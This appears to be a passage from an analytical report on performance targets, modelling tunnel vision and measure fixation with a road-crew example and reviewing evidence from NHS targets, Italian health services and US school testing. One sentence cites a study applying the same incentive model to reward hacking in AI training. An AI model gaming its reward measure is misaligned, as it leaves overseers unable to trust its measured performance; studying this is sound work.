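That last result seems to contradict Holmstrom and Milgrom, who recommend weak incentives because some work has no measure. The results differ because the example so far assumes that effort on one activity does not make another harder. An hour on potholes, for instance, does not make it harder to clear a drain. Gibbons warns that this simplification rules out activities that compete for attention. The crews in the first two rows of the table neglect the drains completely, but the bonus did not cause this, since they work only for pay and would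 have neglected the drains without it.

### When effort is scarce

Two changes to the example make displacement possible. First, suppose the crews care about the town enough that producing a unit of value motivates them as much as a payment of 1 would, so they have a reason to clear drains without being paid for it. Second, suppose they can supply at most 2 units of effort in total.

Without a bonus, the crews put one unit into mending and one into drains. The score is 1 and the value is 2, which is the ideal. The council then introduces a bonus of 1 per point. Mending now brings the crews both the bonus and the satisfaction of useful work, gravel brings only the bonus, and drains bring only the satisfaction. The crews would like to put 2 units into mending, 1 into gravel and 1 into drains, but they have only 2 units in total. They therefore cut each activity by 2/3 of a unit, which leaves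 4/3 for mending and 1/3 each for gravel and drains. The score rises from 1 to 5/3, while the value falls from 2 to 5/3.

The council sees its indicator rise by two thirds. Half of the rise comes from better mending and half from gravel, so a surveyor who counted the holes would confirm only half of it. The crews have also taken 2/3 of a unit of effort away from the drains. They work no harder than before, since their total effort is still 2 and its cost is still 1.

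This case combines tunnel vision and measure fixation. Changing one assumption at a time separates them.

| | Mending | Gravel | Drains | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bonus, effort limited to 2 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| Bonus, effort limited to 2, gravel not counted | 3/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 2 |
| Bonus, no limit on effort | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

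The third row shows only tunnel vision. Every point on the score is real, but the crews have moved half a unit from drains to potholes. The total value is unchanged because, in this example, a unit of either is worth the same however much the town already has. If the first hours on drains prevented the worst floods, the total value would fall.

The last row shows only measure fixation. The crews clear as many drains as they did before the bonus and mend more holes. But a third of their final score comes from holes they filled with gravel instead of mending, and the council pays for those too. Value has gone up, so the council may be pleased, but the crews put in 2 extra units of effort to add 1 unit of value.

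Displacement therefore requires effort that is scarce and shared between tasks, so a target should do little harm to unmeasured work in a department with time to spare. Measure fixation requires only an action that raises the score with less additional effort than real work does. Spare time gives crews no reason to stop tipping gravel, and in the example they tip three times as much once the limit is gone.

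Tunnel vision and measure fixation can also reinforce each other. Filling holes with gravel takes time, and when time is scarce, some of it is taken from work on the drains. A trick that takes no time, such as redefining when a hole counts as reported, would not have this effect.

### Complementary tasks and spillover

Doing more of one task sometimes makes another easier, and economists call such tasks complementary. A road crew that has already parked its lorry and set out its cones to mend a hole, for example, can clear the drain beside it with little extra effort. If only the mending is measured, rewarding it should increase drain clearing too (spillover) instead of reducing it (displacement).

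Holmstrom and Milgrom include both possibilities in the general version of their model, where the agent's cost can be any suitable function of the two efforts. Let *B*₁ be the value of a little more measured work and *B*₂ the value of a little more unmeasured work. If the measure is exact, the best reward for measured work is

*B*₁ − *B*₂(*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂).

*C*₁₂ is how much an extra unit of measured work raises the marginal cost of unmeasured work, and *C*₂₂ is how much an extra unit of unmeasured work raises it. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured work. The formula therefore subtracts the value of the displaced work from the value of the measured work.

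Suppose a unit of either kind of work is worth 1. If each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the best reward is 1/2. If the tasks do not affect each other, the best reward is 1, as in Gibbons's model. If each extra unit of measured work brings half a unit of unmeasured work with it, the best reward is 3/2, which is more than the measured work alone is worth. If a unit of unmeasured work is instead worth 3, and each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of it, the best reward is −1/2, and the principal would do best to discourage the measured work.

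The simpler version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, with one pool of attention, cannot produce spillover because it treats all tasks as equal substitutes, a limitation they acknowledge. Anyone who cites the model as proof that targets always cause neglect is relying on this special case.

Two tasks are complementary in this sense if doing one makes the other easier for the agent. Tasks can also be worth more together than apart, as smooth roads and clear drains are, without one making the other easier. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, that kind of connection does not change the reward in the same way.

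Spillover can also occur when effort on the unmeasured work stays the same. A pupil who learns to read well may do better in science even if the science lessons are no better than before. The measured work is then more valuable than it looks, which raises *B*₁. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to the training of AI systems and likewise note that such links between dimensions reduce neglect but do not eliminate it.

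This second kind of spillover depends on the measured improvement being real. Pupils who have learned to read can use that skill in science, but learning only to guess the answers to a particular reading test does not help them there. Measure fixation can therefore deprive other work of a benefit, even if it takes no time away from that work.

### Staff who care about the work

A reward can displace unmeasured work only if staff were already doing some of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that teachers would teach some thinking skills without extra pay. This willingness to work without extra pay makes little difference in a model with one task, but it can matter a great deal in a model with several, because a reward for one task can displace the work people would otherwise do on the others.

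Motivation can also limit the damage. Chaigneau and Sahuguet model a manager who divides a fixed resource between two dimensions, one measured well and the other poorly. She has a preferred split and dislikes departing from it. If only the first dimension is rewarded, it receives an average share of *α* + *b*/*c*, where *α* is its share in her preferred split, *b* is the rate of the reward and *c* is the strength of her dislike.

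Suppose the organisation wants an equal split and *b*/*c* is 0.2. A manager who agrees with the organisation would give the measured dimension 70 per cent. One who would prefer to give it 30 per cent ends up at 50, as the organisation wanted. Chaigneau and Sahuguet conclude that it can be best to hire people who care more about the poorly measured dimension than the organisation does. The organisation can then keep strong incentives on the measured dimension, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom would weaken them.

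The correction applies only to the average. In each decision, the manager still moves resources to wherever they will raise the measure most, because her reward depends on it. Hiring someone with different preferences changes the manager's starting point but not this response. In Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model, a well-chosen bias therefore corrects tunnel vision better than it corrects the distortion Baker described.

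Chaigneau and Sahuguet's evidence is suggestive at most. Many companies announce environmental and social commitments but barely reward their executives for meeting them. One critic, Walker, called this window dressing. Chaigneau and Sahuguet reply that such companies may be relying on executives who care about these goals anyway. Weak rewards are consistent with both explanations, so a better test would be whether the executives who care most have the weakest rewards for these goals, as the model predicts.

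Motivation can also protect against measure fixation, because a person who values the goal itself gets no satisfaction from an empty action. The table illustrates this with the roads example, keeping the bonus at 1 and the limit on effort at 2 while varying how much the crews care about the value of their work. The second row is the case already described.

| How much crews care about value | Mending | Gravel | Drains | Score | Value |
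|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 3/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| 1/2 | 7/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 11/6 | 4/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Crews that care enough stop using gravel altogether, but in this example no amount of motivation would stop them neglecting the drains to some extent. They regard a mended hole and a clear drain as equally good, so they choose between them based on the bonus. The result would be less stark if drains became more urgent as they were neglected. Even so, it suggests why conscientious staff may be more prone to tunnel vision than to measure fixation, since mending one more hole always does some good and tipping gravel is obviously pointless.

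The table also shows what would happen if the scheme itself weakened the crews' motivation. Either pattern might do this, since staff may lose interest in the job if they no longer have time for work they valued, or if they spend their days on actions they know to be useless. As motivation falls, the score rises from 3/2 to 2 while the value of the work halves.

There is little evidence here of how often measurement makes people less willing to do unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model and Chaigneau and Sahuguet's both treat people's preferences as fixed, so neither includes this effect. van Thiel and Leeuw point out that an organisation that sees an audit as a sign of distrust may sabotage it, for instance by delaying or refusing to cooperate. But they add that this need not make the service worse. Sabotage mainly makes the reported figures less reliable, so it is weak evidence that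 measurement reduces willingness.

If motivation does decline, the damage may be hard to detect afterwards. Suppose the crews' concern for value has fallen from 1 to 1/2 and the council then abolishes the bonus. The crews stop tipping gravel, but they put only half a unit into mending and half a unit into drains. The value of their work falls from 4/3 to 1. The council might conclude that the bonus had been working, although the same crews produced a value of 2 before the council introduced it.

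## What have targets done in health services?

British governments have attached strong rewards and penalties to health indicators since the 1990s, and researchers have used the records to look for tunnel vision and measure fixation. They found some neglect of care that the indicators didn't cover, though it was small where they could measure it, and some scores that rose faster than care improved. An emergency care target led staff to move many patients out just before a deadline, but it still seems to have saved lives.

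### Maternity units and hospital infections

In Smith's 1993 study of maternity units, the performance indicator was the perinatal mortality rate, which counts deaths around birth but excludes those in the first 28 weeks of pregnancy. Goddard and colleagues report that managers concentrated on this rate at the expense of other dimensions of performance, and gave less attention than before to long-term outcomes and to how their decisions affected other parts of the health service. Smith also found some suggestion that the definition had influenced how doctors reported the timing of deaths. If a doctor dates a loss to the 27th week instead of the 28th, the unit's rate improves even though no more babies have survived.

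On the two-question test, this is evidence of displaced attention, but not yet of worse care for mothers. Misdating a death would be misrepresentation.

Infection targets are a similar case with better figures. In 2000 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, criticised English hospitals for monitoring infections poorly and reported that staff had come to tolerate them. The government later set targets for reducing infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics, and *Clostridium difficile*, which causes severe diarrhoea. *Qualitative study of views and experiences of performance management for healthcare-associated infections* (Brewster, Tarrant and Dixon-Woods, 2016) analysed 139 interviews about this regime, 41 with staff of two hospitals and 98 with staff of 19 intensive care units.

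Some staff described tunnel vision in Smith's sense. One consultant thought wound infections deserved more emphasis than the bloodstream infections his unit was working to prevent. An executive listed pneumonia, urinary infections and infected surgical wounds as problems the hospital had tackled less consistently than the headline organisms. But staff also said the targets had worked. Senior managers had started to take infections seriously, and wards had to investigate individual cases.

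The recorded figures support them. Cases of *C. difficile* among people over 65 fell from more than 55,600 in 2006 to about 25,500 in 2010. MRSA bloodstream infections fell from more than 7,000 in 2001/2 to 924 in 2012/13. These counts come from the same surveillance system the targets relied on, so they are not an independent check, but falls of 54 and 87 per cent are hard to explain by changes in reporting alone.

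It is harder to tell here whether the targets drew effort away from other infections, because the interviews contain opinions about those infections but no counts of them. The targets may also have reduced other infections, since a nurse who washes her hands because of MRSA removes other bacteria too. Infection control had itself been neglected before the targets. The interviews are therefore reasonable evidence of real improvement with some tunnel vision, but confirming the tunnel vision would require counts of the untargeted infections before and after the targets.

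### The pay scheme for family doctors

Family doctors provide a better test of neglect, because researchers could count both the rewarded and the unrewarded things they did for patients. In April 2004 the NHS introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which tied up to 25 per cent of a general practice's income to its results on 146 indicators. Seventy-six of these covered clinical care for ten groups of long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease. The rest covered the practice's organisation and patients' experience.

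A practice earned points according to the share of its eligible patients for whom it met the indicator. For example, one indicator required that patients with heart disease had their blood pressure recorded in the past 15 months. In the first two years, practices began earning points for such records at 25 per cent of patients and usually earned no more above 90 per cent. Doctors could exclude patients for whom a test or treatment was unsuitable.

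According to *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011), the designers chose a wide range of indicators partly to stop doctors from focusing on too few activities and neglecting others.

### Did unrewarded care suffer?

Doran and colleagues used the records of 653,500 patients in 148 English practices. From 428 published indicators of good care, they selected 42 that they could measure consistently. The scheme rewarded 23 of these and did not reward the other 19. They projected each indicator's trend over the three years to March 2003 forward and compared the projection with what practices did in the first and third years of the scheme. They left out the year just before the scheme began because practices already knew by then what it would reward.

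| Percentage points above or below the earlier trend | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded tests and records | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Rewarded treatments | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unrewarded tests and records | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Unrewarded treatments | −0.9 | −1.7 |

In the first year, performance on the rewarded activities rose sharply. The two groups of unrewarded activities differed only slightly from trend, and neither difference was statistically significant. By the third year, both groups had fallen below trend, and seven of the nine unrewarded tests and records were significantly below it.

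Care can be "below trend" and still have improved. In 2000–1, practices had a blood sugar result on record for 25 per cent of their patients with high blood pressure. By 2006–7 they had one for 78 per cent. The earlier trend would have taken the figure to 91 per cent, and the scheme's apparent harm is the difference.

The finding therefore depends on whether the trend would have continued. The whole country adopted the scheme at once, so there were no practices without it for comparison. Doran and colleagues checked their method by using the first two years to predict the third, which also came before any payments, and the predictions were close. They also used a statistical transformation that makes the predicted rate for an activity approach 100 per cent gradually instead of passing it.

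Their results still call for some caution, because by the third year six of the 23 rewarded activities were also significantly below their projected rates. Lack of a reward can hardly explain these shortfalls, so some of the projections may have been too steep. However, five of the six activities had reached between 89 and 94 per cent of patients, so practices had little left to gain. The sixth, blood sugar testing for people with high blood pressure, had much more room to improve, but its progress also slowed.

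Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, and their evidence on unrewarded indicators comes from this one study. They also report a survey that found a small but significant decline after 2004 in patients' ratings of continuity of care, roughly how consistently they see the same doctor. In interviews, many practice staff said the indicators left less attention for patients' own concerns. Together, these findings make a small amount of displacement likely. It took more than a year to appear, so an evaluation that stopped after the first year would have missed it.

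### Spillover in the same scheme

Sutton, Elder and colleagues (2008) found the opposite effect in *Record rewards*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2010. They studied how often 315 Scottish practices recorded five risk factors: blood pressure, smoking, cholesterol, body mass index and alcohol consumption. Their data covered 391,323 patients aged 45 and over from 2000 to 2006.

Under the scheme, the risk factors that practices were rewarded for recording depended on the patient's condition. For a patient with heart disease, a practice could earn points by recording blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but not weight or drinking. Many patients had several conditions, so a check that earned nothing for one illness could earn points for another. Sutton and colleagues put each patient into a single group to avoid counting such checks as unrewarded.

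| Type of record | Estimated effect of the scheme, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rewarded, patient has a targeted condition | +19.9 |
| Rewarded, patient has no targeted condition | +5.3 |
| Unrewarded but recommended, patient has a targeted condition | +10.9 |
| Other unrewarded, patient has a targeted condition | +5.0 |

The most natural explanation is that the tasks are complementary. Once a heart patient has come in for a blood pressure check, the nurse needs little extra time to weigh him and ask how much he drinks. The scheme paid for many records that practices had already been making, so each additional record cost the NHS about £50. Counting the spillover reduces this to about £25.

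These estimates are relative, however, because Sutton and colleagues measured the effects against unrewarded records for patients who had none of the targeted conditions. If practices had shifted effort away from those patients, the comparison group would have fallen behind, and the shift would look like spillover to the other patients. Recording increased for every group over the period, but the method cannot rule out that some groups gained less than they would have without the scheme.

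The two studies are compatible. The Scottish data end after the second year of the scheme, and displacement in England appeared only in the third. The activities also differ. Sutton and colleagues studied simple checks on patients who were often already in the room, while the English list includes thyroid tests for people with dementia and drugs for osteoporosis, which a blood pressure appointment doesn't make easier. Even in the English data, one unrewarded activity, recording the weight of patients with osteoarthritis, exceeded its trend by 11.6 points. Sutton and colleagues also cite a smaller study by Steel and colleagues, in which unrewarded care improved for conditions that the scheme covered, such as asthma, but not for depression or osteoarthritis.

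Rewarding one activity can therefore improve closely related care while worsening less related care. An average over all unrewarded care may hide both effects.

### Better care or better records?

The results so far concern the displacement question. The audit question is difficult to answer because most of the data come from records the practices kept themselves.

Changes in recording clearly explain some of the rise. Five of the six activities that rose furthest above trend in Doran and colleagues' study consisted of noting whether the patient smoked. Practices may have begun asking patients, or begun writing down answers they already knew. But Doran and colleagues found no consistent difference between results that practices entered themselves and results from laboratories, which a practice would find harder to embellish.

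Accurate blood pressure records can still mislead. Ho and colleagues report that the readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of the year, and tended to be at the payment target. When the scheme temporarily tightened the target for younger patients, doctors became more likely to take a second reading, especially when the first had missed the new target, in which case repeat testing rose by 8.8 percentage points. The share of patients prescribed blood pressure drugs also rose, by 1.2 percentage points.

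Repeating a reading is often sound practice, because blood pressure varies from minute to minute. But a doctor who repeats only the failed readings and stops at the first success will make blood pressure control look better than it is. Suppose a patient's pressure is above the target two thirds of the time and the readings are independent. A single reading has a one in three chance of meeting the target. If the doctor takes up to three, the chance that one of them meets it is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent. The patient is no healthier and nobody has recorded a false number, so this part of the rise is measure fixation, whereas the extra prescriptions were a real change in treatment.

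People with severe mental illness often die early from heart disease, so the scheme rewarded practices for reviewing their physical health every year. *Financial incentives improve recognition but not treatment of cardiovascular risk factors* (Wilson, Rhodes and Payne, 2017) compared 67,239 such patients with 359,951 others. Practices identified more risk factors after the reward began, but did not treat more of them. If the purpose of the review is to prevent heart disease, much of its value depends on treating the risk factors it finds.

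Hospital admissions and deaths are closer to true audit measures, since practices do not record them for payment. Ho and colleagues describe a study of emergency admissions that good primary care can often prevent. By the third year, admissions for conditions in the scheme had fallen by about 8 per cent relative to other admissions, though other policies may have contributed. *Incentives paid to UK doctors to improve health care have little impact* (Thomas, 2016) reports a study comparing deaths in the United Kingdom with those in a statistical composite of 27 other rich countries that had no such scheme. The reductions were modest and not statistically significant. This result is consistent with a small benefit, but not with one as large as the rise in the scores might suggest.

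### What happened when the payments stopped

Removing a reward gives researchers another way to tell changes in care from changes in recording. If doctors were ticking a box only because they were paid to, they should stop ticking it when the payment ends. If they also stop doing the work, measures that do not depend on their ticks should fall too.

In 2014 the NHS in England stopped paying practices for some of the indicators. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) tracked 12 of these, and six that were still paid for, in 2,819 practices with more than 20 million patients. Performance on all 12 fell in the first year, while performance on the other six changed little. The share of patients with high blood pressure who had lifestyle advice recorded fell by 62.3 percentage points, and the share of patients with an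 underactive thyroid who had a thyroid test recorded fell by 12.1 points.

Laboratory results enter the patient's record automatically, so the drop in thyroid tests means that doctors ordered fewer of them. The drop in recorded advice could mean that doctors gave less advice or that they gave it without recording it. We can't assume that the 50-point difference between the two drops reflects only a change in recording, because advice may be the first thing a busy doctor drops. Minchin and colleagues concluded that both recording and care had changed.

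Scotland went further and abolished the whole scheme in 2016, while England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) tracked 16 indicators in almost every practice in both countries, using England as the comparison group that had been missing in 2004.

| Indicator | Scotland relative to England after three years, percentage points |
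|---|---|
| Care plan on record for serious mental illness | −40.2 |
| Foot examination on record for diabetes | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure within the limit, five groups of patients | −12.7 to −18.5 |
| Blood sugar within the loosest limit, diabetes | −5.0 |
| Flu vaccination; drugs against blood clots in heart disease | No significant difference |

The largest falls are in the items that practices recorded by ticking a box, while the treatments in the last row stayed fairly steady. This suggests that much of the loss was a drop in recording.

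The blood pressure figures may be less alarming than they look. Ho and colleagues point out that the indicator counts a patient with no recent reading as a failure. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure, measures 90 of them and finds 80 within the limit, for a score of 80 per cent. If it later measures only 75 and the same proportion pass, the score drops to 67 per cent, although nobody's blood pressure has changed. Measuring fewer patients still makes care worse, since a doctor cannot treat a problem that nobody has found, but the harm is smaller than if the blood pressure of 13 more patients had risen above the limit.

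Across all the studies, Ho and colleagues found that introducing a payment raised the typical indicator 6.1 points above trend after one year, but only 0.7 after three. Removing a payment lowered the typical indicator by 10.7 points after one year and 12.8 after three. For 14 groups of similar indicators with data on both introduction and removal, the typical three-year gain from introducing a payment was 1.4 points, and the typical loss from removing one was 3.9.

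One would expect the losses to exceed the gains if payment had weakened doctors' own motivation, as with the road crews who did less after the bonus than before it. Ho and colleagues mention this possibility, but the comparison is uneven because researchers measured the gains against a trend that was already rising and the losses against a stable level. If care had been about to level off in 2004 anyway, the payments achieved more than calculated, and the gains and losses might be about equal.

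The answer to the audit question is therefore "partly". The scheme produced some real improvement, most of it early, and a good deal of extra recording. Doran and colleagues also found a small displacement, so the scheme as a whole falls between the four cells of the two-question table, and different indicators belong in different cells.

England has since cut the number of indicators and now also pays practices for taking part in quality improvement projects. In Tower Hamlets, in east London, local health managers let practices leave the national scheme without losing money if they joined a local one that promoted more holistic care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, report that 29 of the 36 practices left, and that those practices' results on the national indicators fell slightly. The fall could have occurred because doctors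 moved some effort to work that the national indicators miss, or because they simply made less effort. Only measuring the holistic care itself could show which explanation is right.

### The four-hour emergency target

In 2002 the government set a four-hour limit on the time patients spend in English emergency departments. As *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* recounts, the target at first covered 90 per cent of patients and rose to 98 per cent by 2005. A new government lowered it to 95 per cent in 2010.

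The clock starts when the patient arrives and stops when the hospital admits, transfers or discharges them. A greeting from a "hello nurse" does not stop it. *Games People Play*, a commentary on a similar target in New Zealand, points out that the length of a visit also depends on free beds, scanners and specialists elsewhere in the hospital, which the emergency department does not control. To meet the English target honestly, a hospital had to speed up other departments as well as the emergency department.

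Mason and colleagues (2012) analysed 735,588 visits to 15 English emergency departments over four years. According to the systematic review *Emergency department crowding*, the share of patients who left within four hours rose from 83.9 to 96.3 per cent, and the median stay of admitted patients fell by 25 minutes. Mason and colleagues also found that departures bunched just before the four-hour mark. Many critics took this as a sign that hospitals were putting the time limit ahead of patients' needs.

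Bunching shows that the target changed what staff did, since nothing about illness would make patients ready to leave after three hours and fifty minutes in particular. But it does not show whether the change was good. Most people file their tax returns shortly before the deadline, for example, without making the returns any less complete.

Suppose that 100 patients come to a department. Before the target, 84 leave after two hours and 16 after five. Afterwards, 12 of the 16 slow cases leave at three hours and fifty minutes. There are at least three ways in which the hospital could have done this:

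- **Faster treatment:** a specialist comes down sooner, and the 12 patients leave with their treatment finished.
- **A side ward:** staff move the 12 patients to another room, where they wait for the same specialist until the fifth hour.
- **Swapped places:** staff treat the 12 patients sooner by keeping 12 quick cases waiting, who now also leave at three hours and fifty minutes.

| | Leave within four hours | Leave at 3 h 50 min | Average time in the department | Average time until treatment ends |
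|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target | 84% | 0 | 2 h 29 min | 2 h 29 min |
| Faster treatment | 96% | 12 | 2 h 20 min | 2 h 20 min |
| Side ward | 96% | 12 | 2 h 20 min | 2 h 29 min |
| Swapped places | 96% | 24 | 2 h 34 min | 2 h 34 min |

Treating patients faster, moving them to a side ward and swapping their places in the queue all produce the same score and a spike in departures just before the deadline. Faster treatment is a real improvement. Moving patients to a side ward is measure fixation, and even the average time in the department doesn't reveal it, because the clock stops while those patients are still waiting. Swapping places shortens the longest visits but lengthens the average one, so whether it is an improvement depends on how much worse a five-hour visit is than a four-hour one. Researchers have to follow patients after they leave the department to tell the three practices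 apart.

### Did the emergency target harm patients?

Kelman and Friedman (2009) tested whether effort shifted away from unmeasured performance and whether changes made waiting times look better than they were. These harms roughly correspond to tunnel vision and measure fixation, respectively. Waiting times had improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and Kelman and Friedman found no evidence of either harm in their data.

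In a 2018 working paper, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye used the bunching in the distribution around the four-hour mark to estimate how long the affected patients would have stayed without the target, and what would have happened to them. They estimated that the target shortened these patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14 per cent.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye also found distorted decisions. Doctors carried out more intensive treatment in the emergency department and admitted more patients to hospital, which is expensive. The extra admissions, rather than the shorter waits, might therefore have saved the lives. But after comparing patients of different severity and hospitals with different degrees of crowding, they concluded that the shorter waits were the more likely cause.

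Deaths are a strong audit measure here because the target did not reward hospitals for preventing them, and moving a patient to a side ward stops the waiting-time clock without making the patient less likely to die. If hospitals had met the target mostly by moving people from one queue to another, mortality should not have fallen.

*National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department*, however, cites a systematic review that concluded the target had not consistently improved clinical outcomes. The two findings do not necessarily conflict. Most emergency patients are in no danger of dying, so an effect on deaths can be hard to detect in studies of a few hospitals.

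There is also some evidence that the target displaced other work. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* describes a study in which junior doctors lost training opportunities under pressure from the target. They practised skills such as complex stitching less often because the department sent those patients to other specialists. The four-hour figure does not cover training. Neglecting training would harm future patients most, and a study of deaths within weeks of a visit would not detect that harm.

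The present evidence suggests that, in the years when hospitals were meeting the target, it mainly led to genuine improvement, with some tunnel vision and probably some measure fixation in individual hospitals. According to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*, England as a whole has missed even the lower target of 95 per cent since July 2015. A 2019 review proposed new standards that included the average time in the department, which would at least have shown the swapped places in the example.

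### Both at once in Italy

The 2026 study of Italy's health service looked for side effects between the state and the regions, between regions and hospitals, and between hospitals and their staff. Rotondo and colleagues interviewed 13 officials and managers and held focus groups with 120 health professionals. They found 19 of the 20 side effects on an existing list, including tunnel vision and measure fixation, and reported that the two often occur together.

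The models in the previous section give a reason to expect this, since a trick that takes staff time leaves less for unmeasured work. But Rotondo and colleagues use "measurement fixation" more broadly than Smith did. They say it occurs when regions use the national indicators to control hospital managers, or when publicity about the results matters more than the professionals do. A manager under such pressure may well neglect unmeasured work even if no score has risen without a real improvement. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how often Smith's two problems coincide.

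Their interviews are more informative about how attention follows incentives. In principle, regional executives considered the indicators that bring regions money and autonomy no more important than those that affect only hospitals' reputation. But an executive from a region under state administration said his region prioritized the first set because its rewards and resources depended on those indicators. Both sets are measured, so this is not tunnel vision in the strict sense. It suggests that adding an indicator for a neglected dimension may do little for it if something else carries a stronger incentive.

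## What have test-based targets done in schools?

Rewards for test scores have usually raised the rewarded scores by more than they raised learning, though part of the rise often reflected real learning, especially in mathematics. There is less evidence on whether rewards lead schools to neglect other subjects. American schools moved teaching time from science and social studies to reading, but it is unclear how much this hurt pupils. In one Indian trial, pupils improved even in subjects for which their teachers earned no reward. Researchers can separate measure fixation from tunnel vision more clearly in schools than in hospitals, because they can give pupils a second test that carries no reward.

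### Going back to the old test

In the 1980s many American school districts began to hold teachers and pupils to account for test scores, and the scores rose. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, tested whether pupils had learned more. They studied third-graders, aged eight or nine, in a large, poor urban district that they kept anonymous. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C, and then it switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools. By then teachers had had four years to get used to Test B, and they had no reason to prepare anyone for Test C.

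The scores are in grade equivalents, which are years and months of schooling. A score of 3.7 is average for an American pupil in the spring of third grade, when the district held its tests.

| Year | Test | Did the district judge schools by it? | Maths score of the median school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C | Yes | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, newly introduced | Yes | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B | Yes | 4.3 |
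| 1990 | Test C | No | 3.8 |

The district's own figures showed a sharp drop when the test changed and then a recovery of about six months. Test C showed no such recovery. Its national averages were also older and easier to beat, and using newer ones lowers the last score in the table to 3.7. The median school therefore scored 3.7 both in 1987, on an unfamiliar test, and in 1990, on a test its pupils had not prepared for. This comparison is rough because the tests differ, but it suggests that the recovery came largely from getting used to Test B. Researchers use the term "score inflation" for the part of a rise in scores that does not reflect better knowledge of the subject.

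Teachers knew Test C well in 1986, so that year's score of 4.25 was probably inflated too. The fall to 3.8 in 1990 therefore does not necessarily mean that pupils knew less mathematics than in 1986.

Pupils may not try on a test that doesn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a second version of Test B, with different questions of the same type, a few weeks after the official one. This version didn't count either, but scores on it were within a month of the official scores, so low effort probably explains little of the six-month gap. The result also suggests that teachers had not drilled pupils on the exact questions in the official version.

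Test C might also have covered different topics, so the researchers wrote a test with the same content as Test B but different formats, such as questions that pupils answered in their own words. They also gave it to pupils in two other districts so that they could allow for the formats being harder. In maths, pupils still scored seven months lower on it than on Test B, at the 46th national percentile instead of the 61st. Many had apparently learned to answer questions about a topic only in Test B's format.

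The reading results were less consistent. Pupils scored three months lower on the test with new formats, but the median school did about equally well on Tests B and C in 1990. Reading scores on Test B had risen by only a month since 1987, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, objects in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that it depends heavily on one unnamed district and unnamed tests. Nobody outside the team can check the result. The researchers kept the names secret because another district had withdrawn from the study for fear of the political consequences. Still, a single district that agreed to take part can show only that large score inflation is possible. To find out whether it is common, researchers needed places where the scores were public.

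### Texas and the national assessment

From 1994 Texas tested reading and maths in most grades. Pupils had to pass to graduate from high school, and the results affected how the state judged teachers and principals. Scores rose so much that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared this rise with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test of a sample of pupils. Pupils and teachers gain nothing from a good result on the national test. Outsiders run it, whereas Texas teachers gave the state test to their own classes.

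Researchers express gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread, so that they can compare results from different tests. For scale, a Tennessee experiment with much smaller classes raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders in Texas gained 0.31 in reading on the state test but only 0.13 on the national one. Black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49 on the state test, while pupils of colour as a group gained 0.15 on the national one. The national gains were thus roughly a third to two fifths the size of the state gains. Not all of the national gains can be credited to the Texas scheme, because reading improved across the country. White pupils in Texas gained only 0.08 more than white pupils nationally, and pupils of colour in Texas gained no more than those elsewhere.

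Fourth-grade maths was the exception. Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on the national test from 1992 to 1996, well above the national trend. The state scores rose even more, so they overstated the improvement, but much of it was real.

Another team at the same research organisation, RAND, had praised Texas's national results a few months earlier. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* notes that the two reports seemed to contradict each other and that the more critical one came out two weeks before a presidential election. The reports conflict less than the headlines implied, because they asked different questions. The first team compared states after allowing for pupils' backgrounds and found that Texas did well. Klein and colleagues asked whether the state's own test measured the size of the improvement accurately, which it might not do even if the state's schools were good.

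The reading gap between white and black fourth-graders also differed between the two tests. On the national test, it was a full standard deviation in 1998 and had grown slightly. On the state test, it was about half as large and shrinking. This may be because schools with many poor pupils spent more time on test preparation. The state test may also have been too easy for the best pupils, who could not score above the maximum while others caught up. An easy test would narrow the gap without any coaching, but it would also hold down the average gain, so it cannot explain why state scores rose faster than national ones.

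Klein and colleagues also gave about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools three other tests, which carried no rewards. Scores on the state maths test had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on another maths test among individual pupils, but 0.02 among school averages. A correlation normally rises when researchers average scores by school, because individual luck cancels out. The correlation between two of the unrewarded tests, for example, rose from 0.55 to 0.78.

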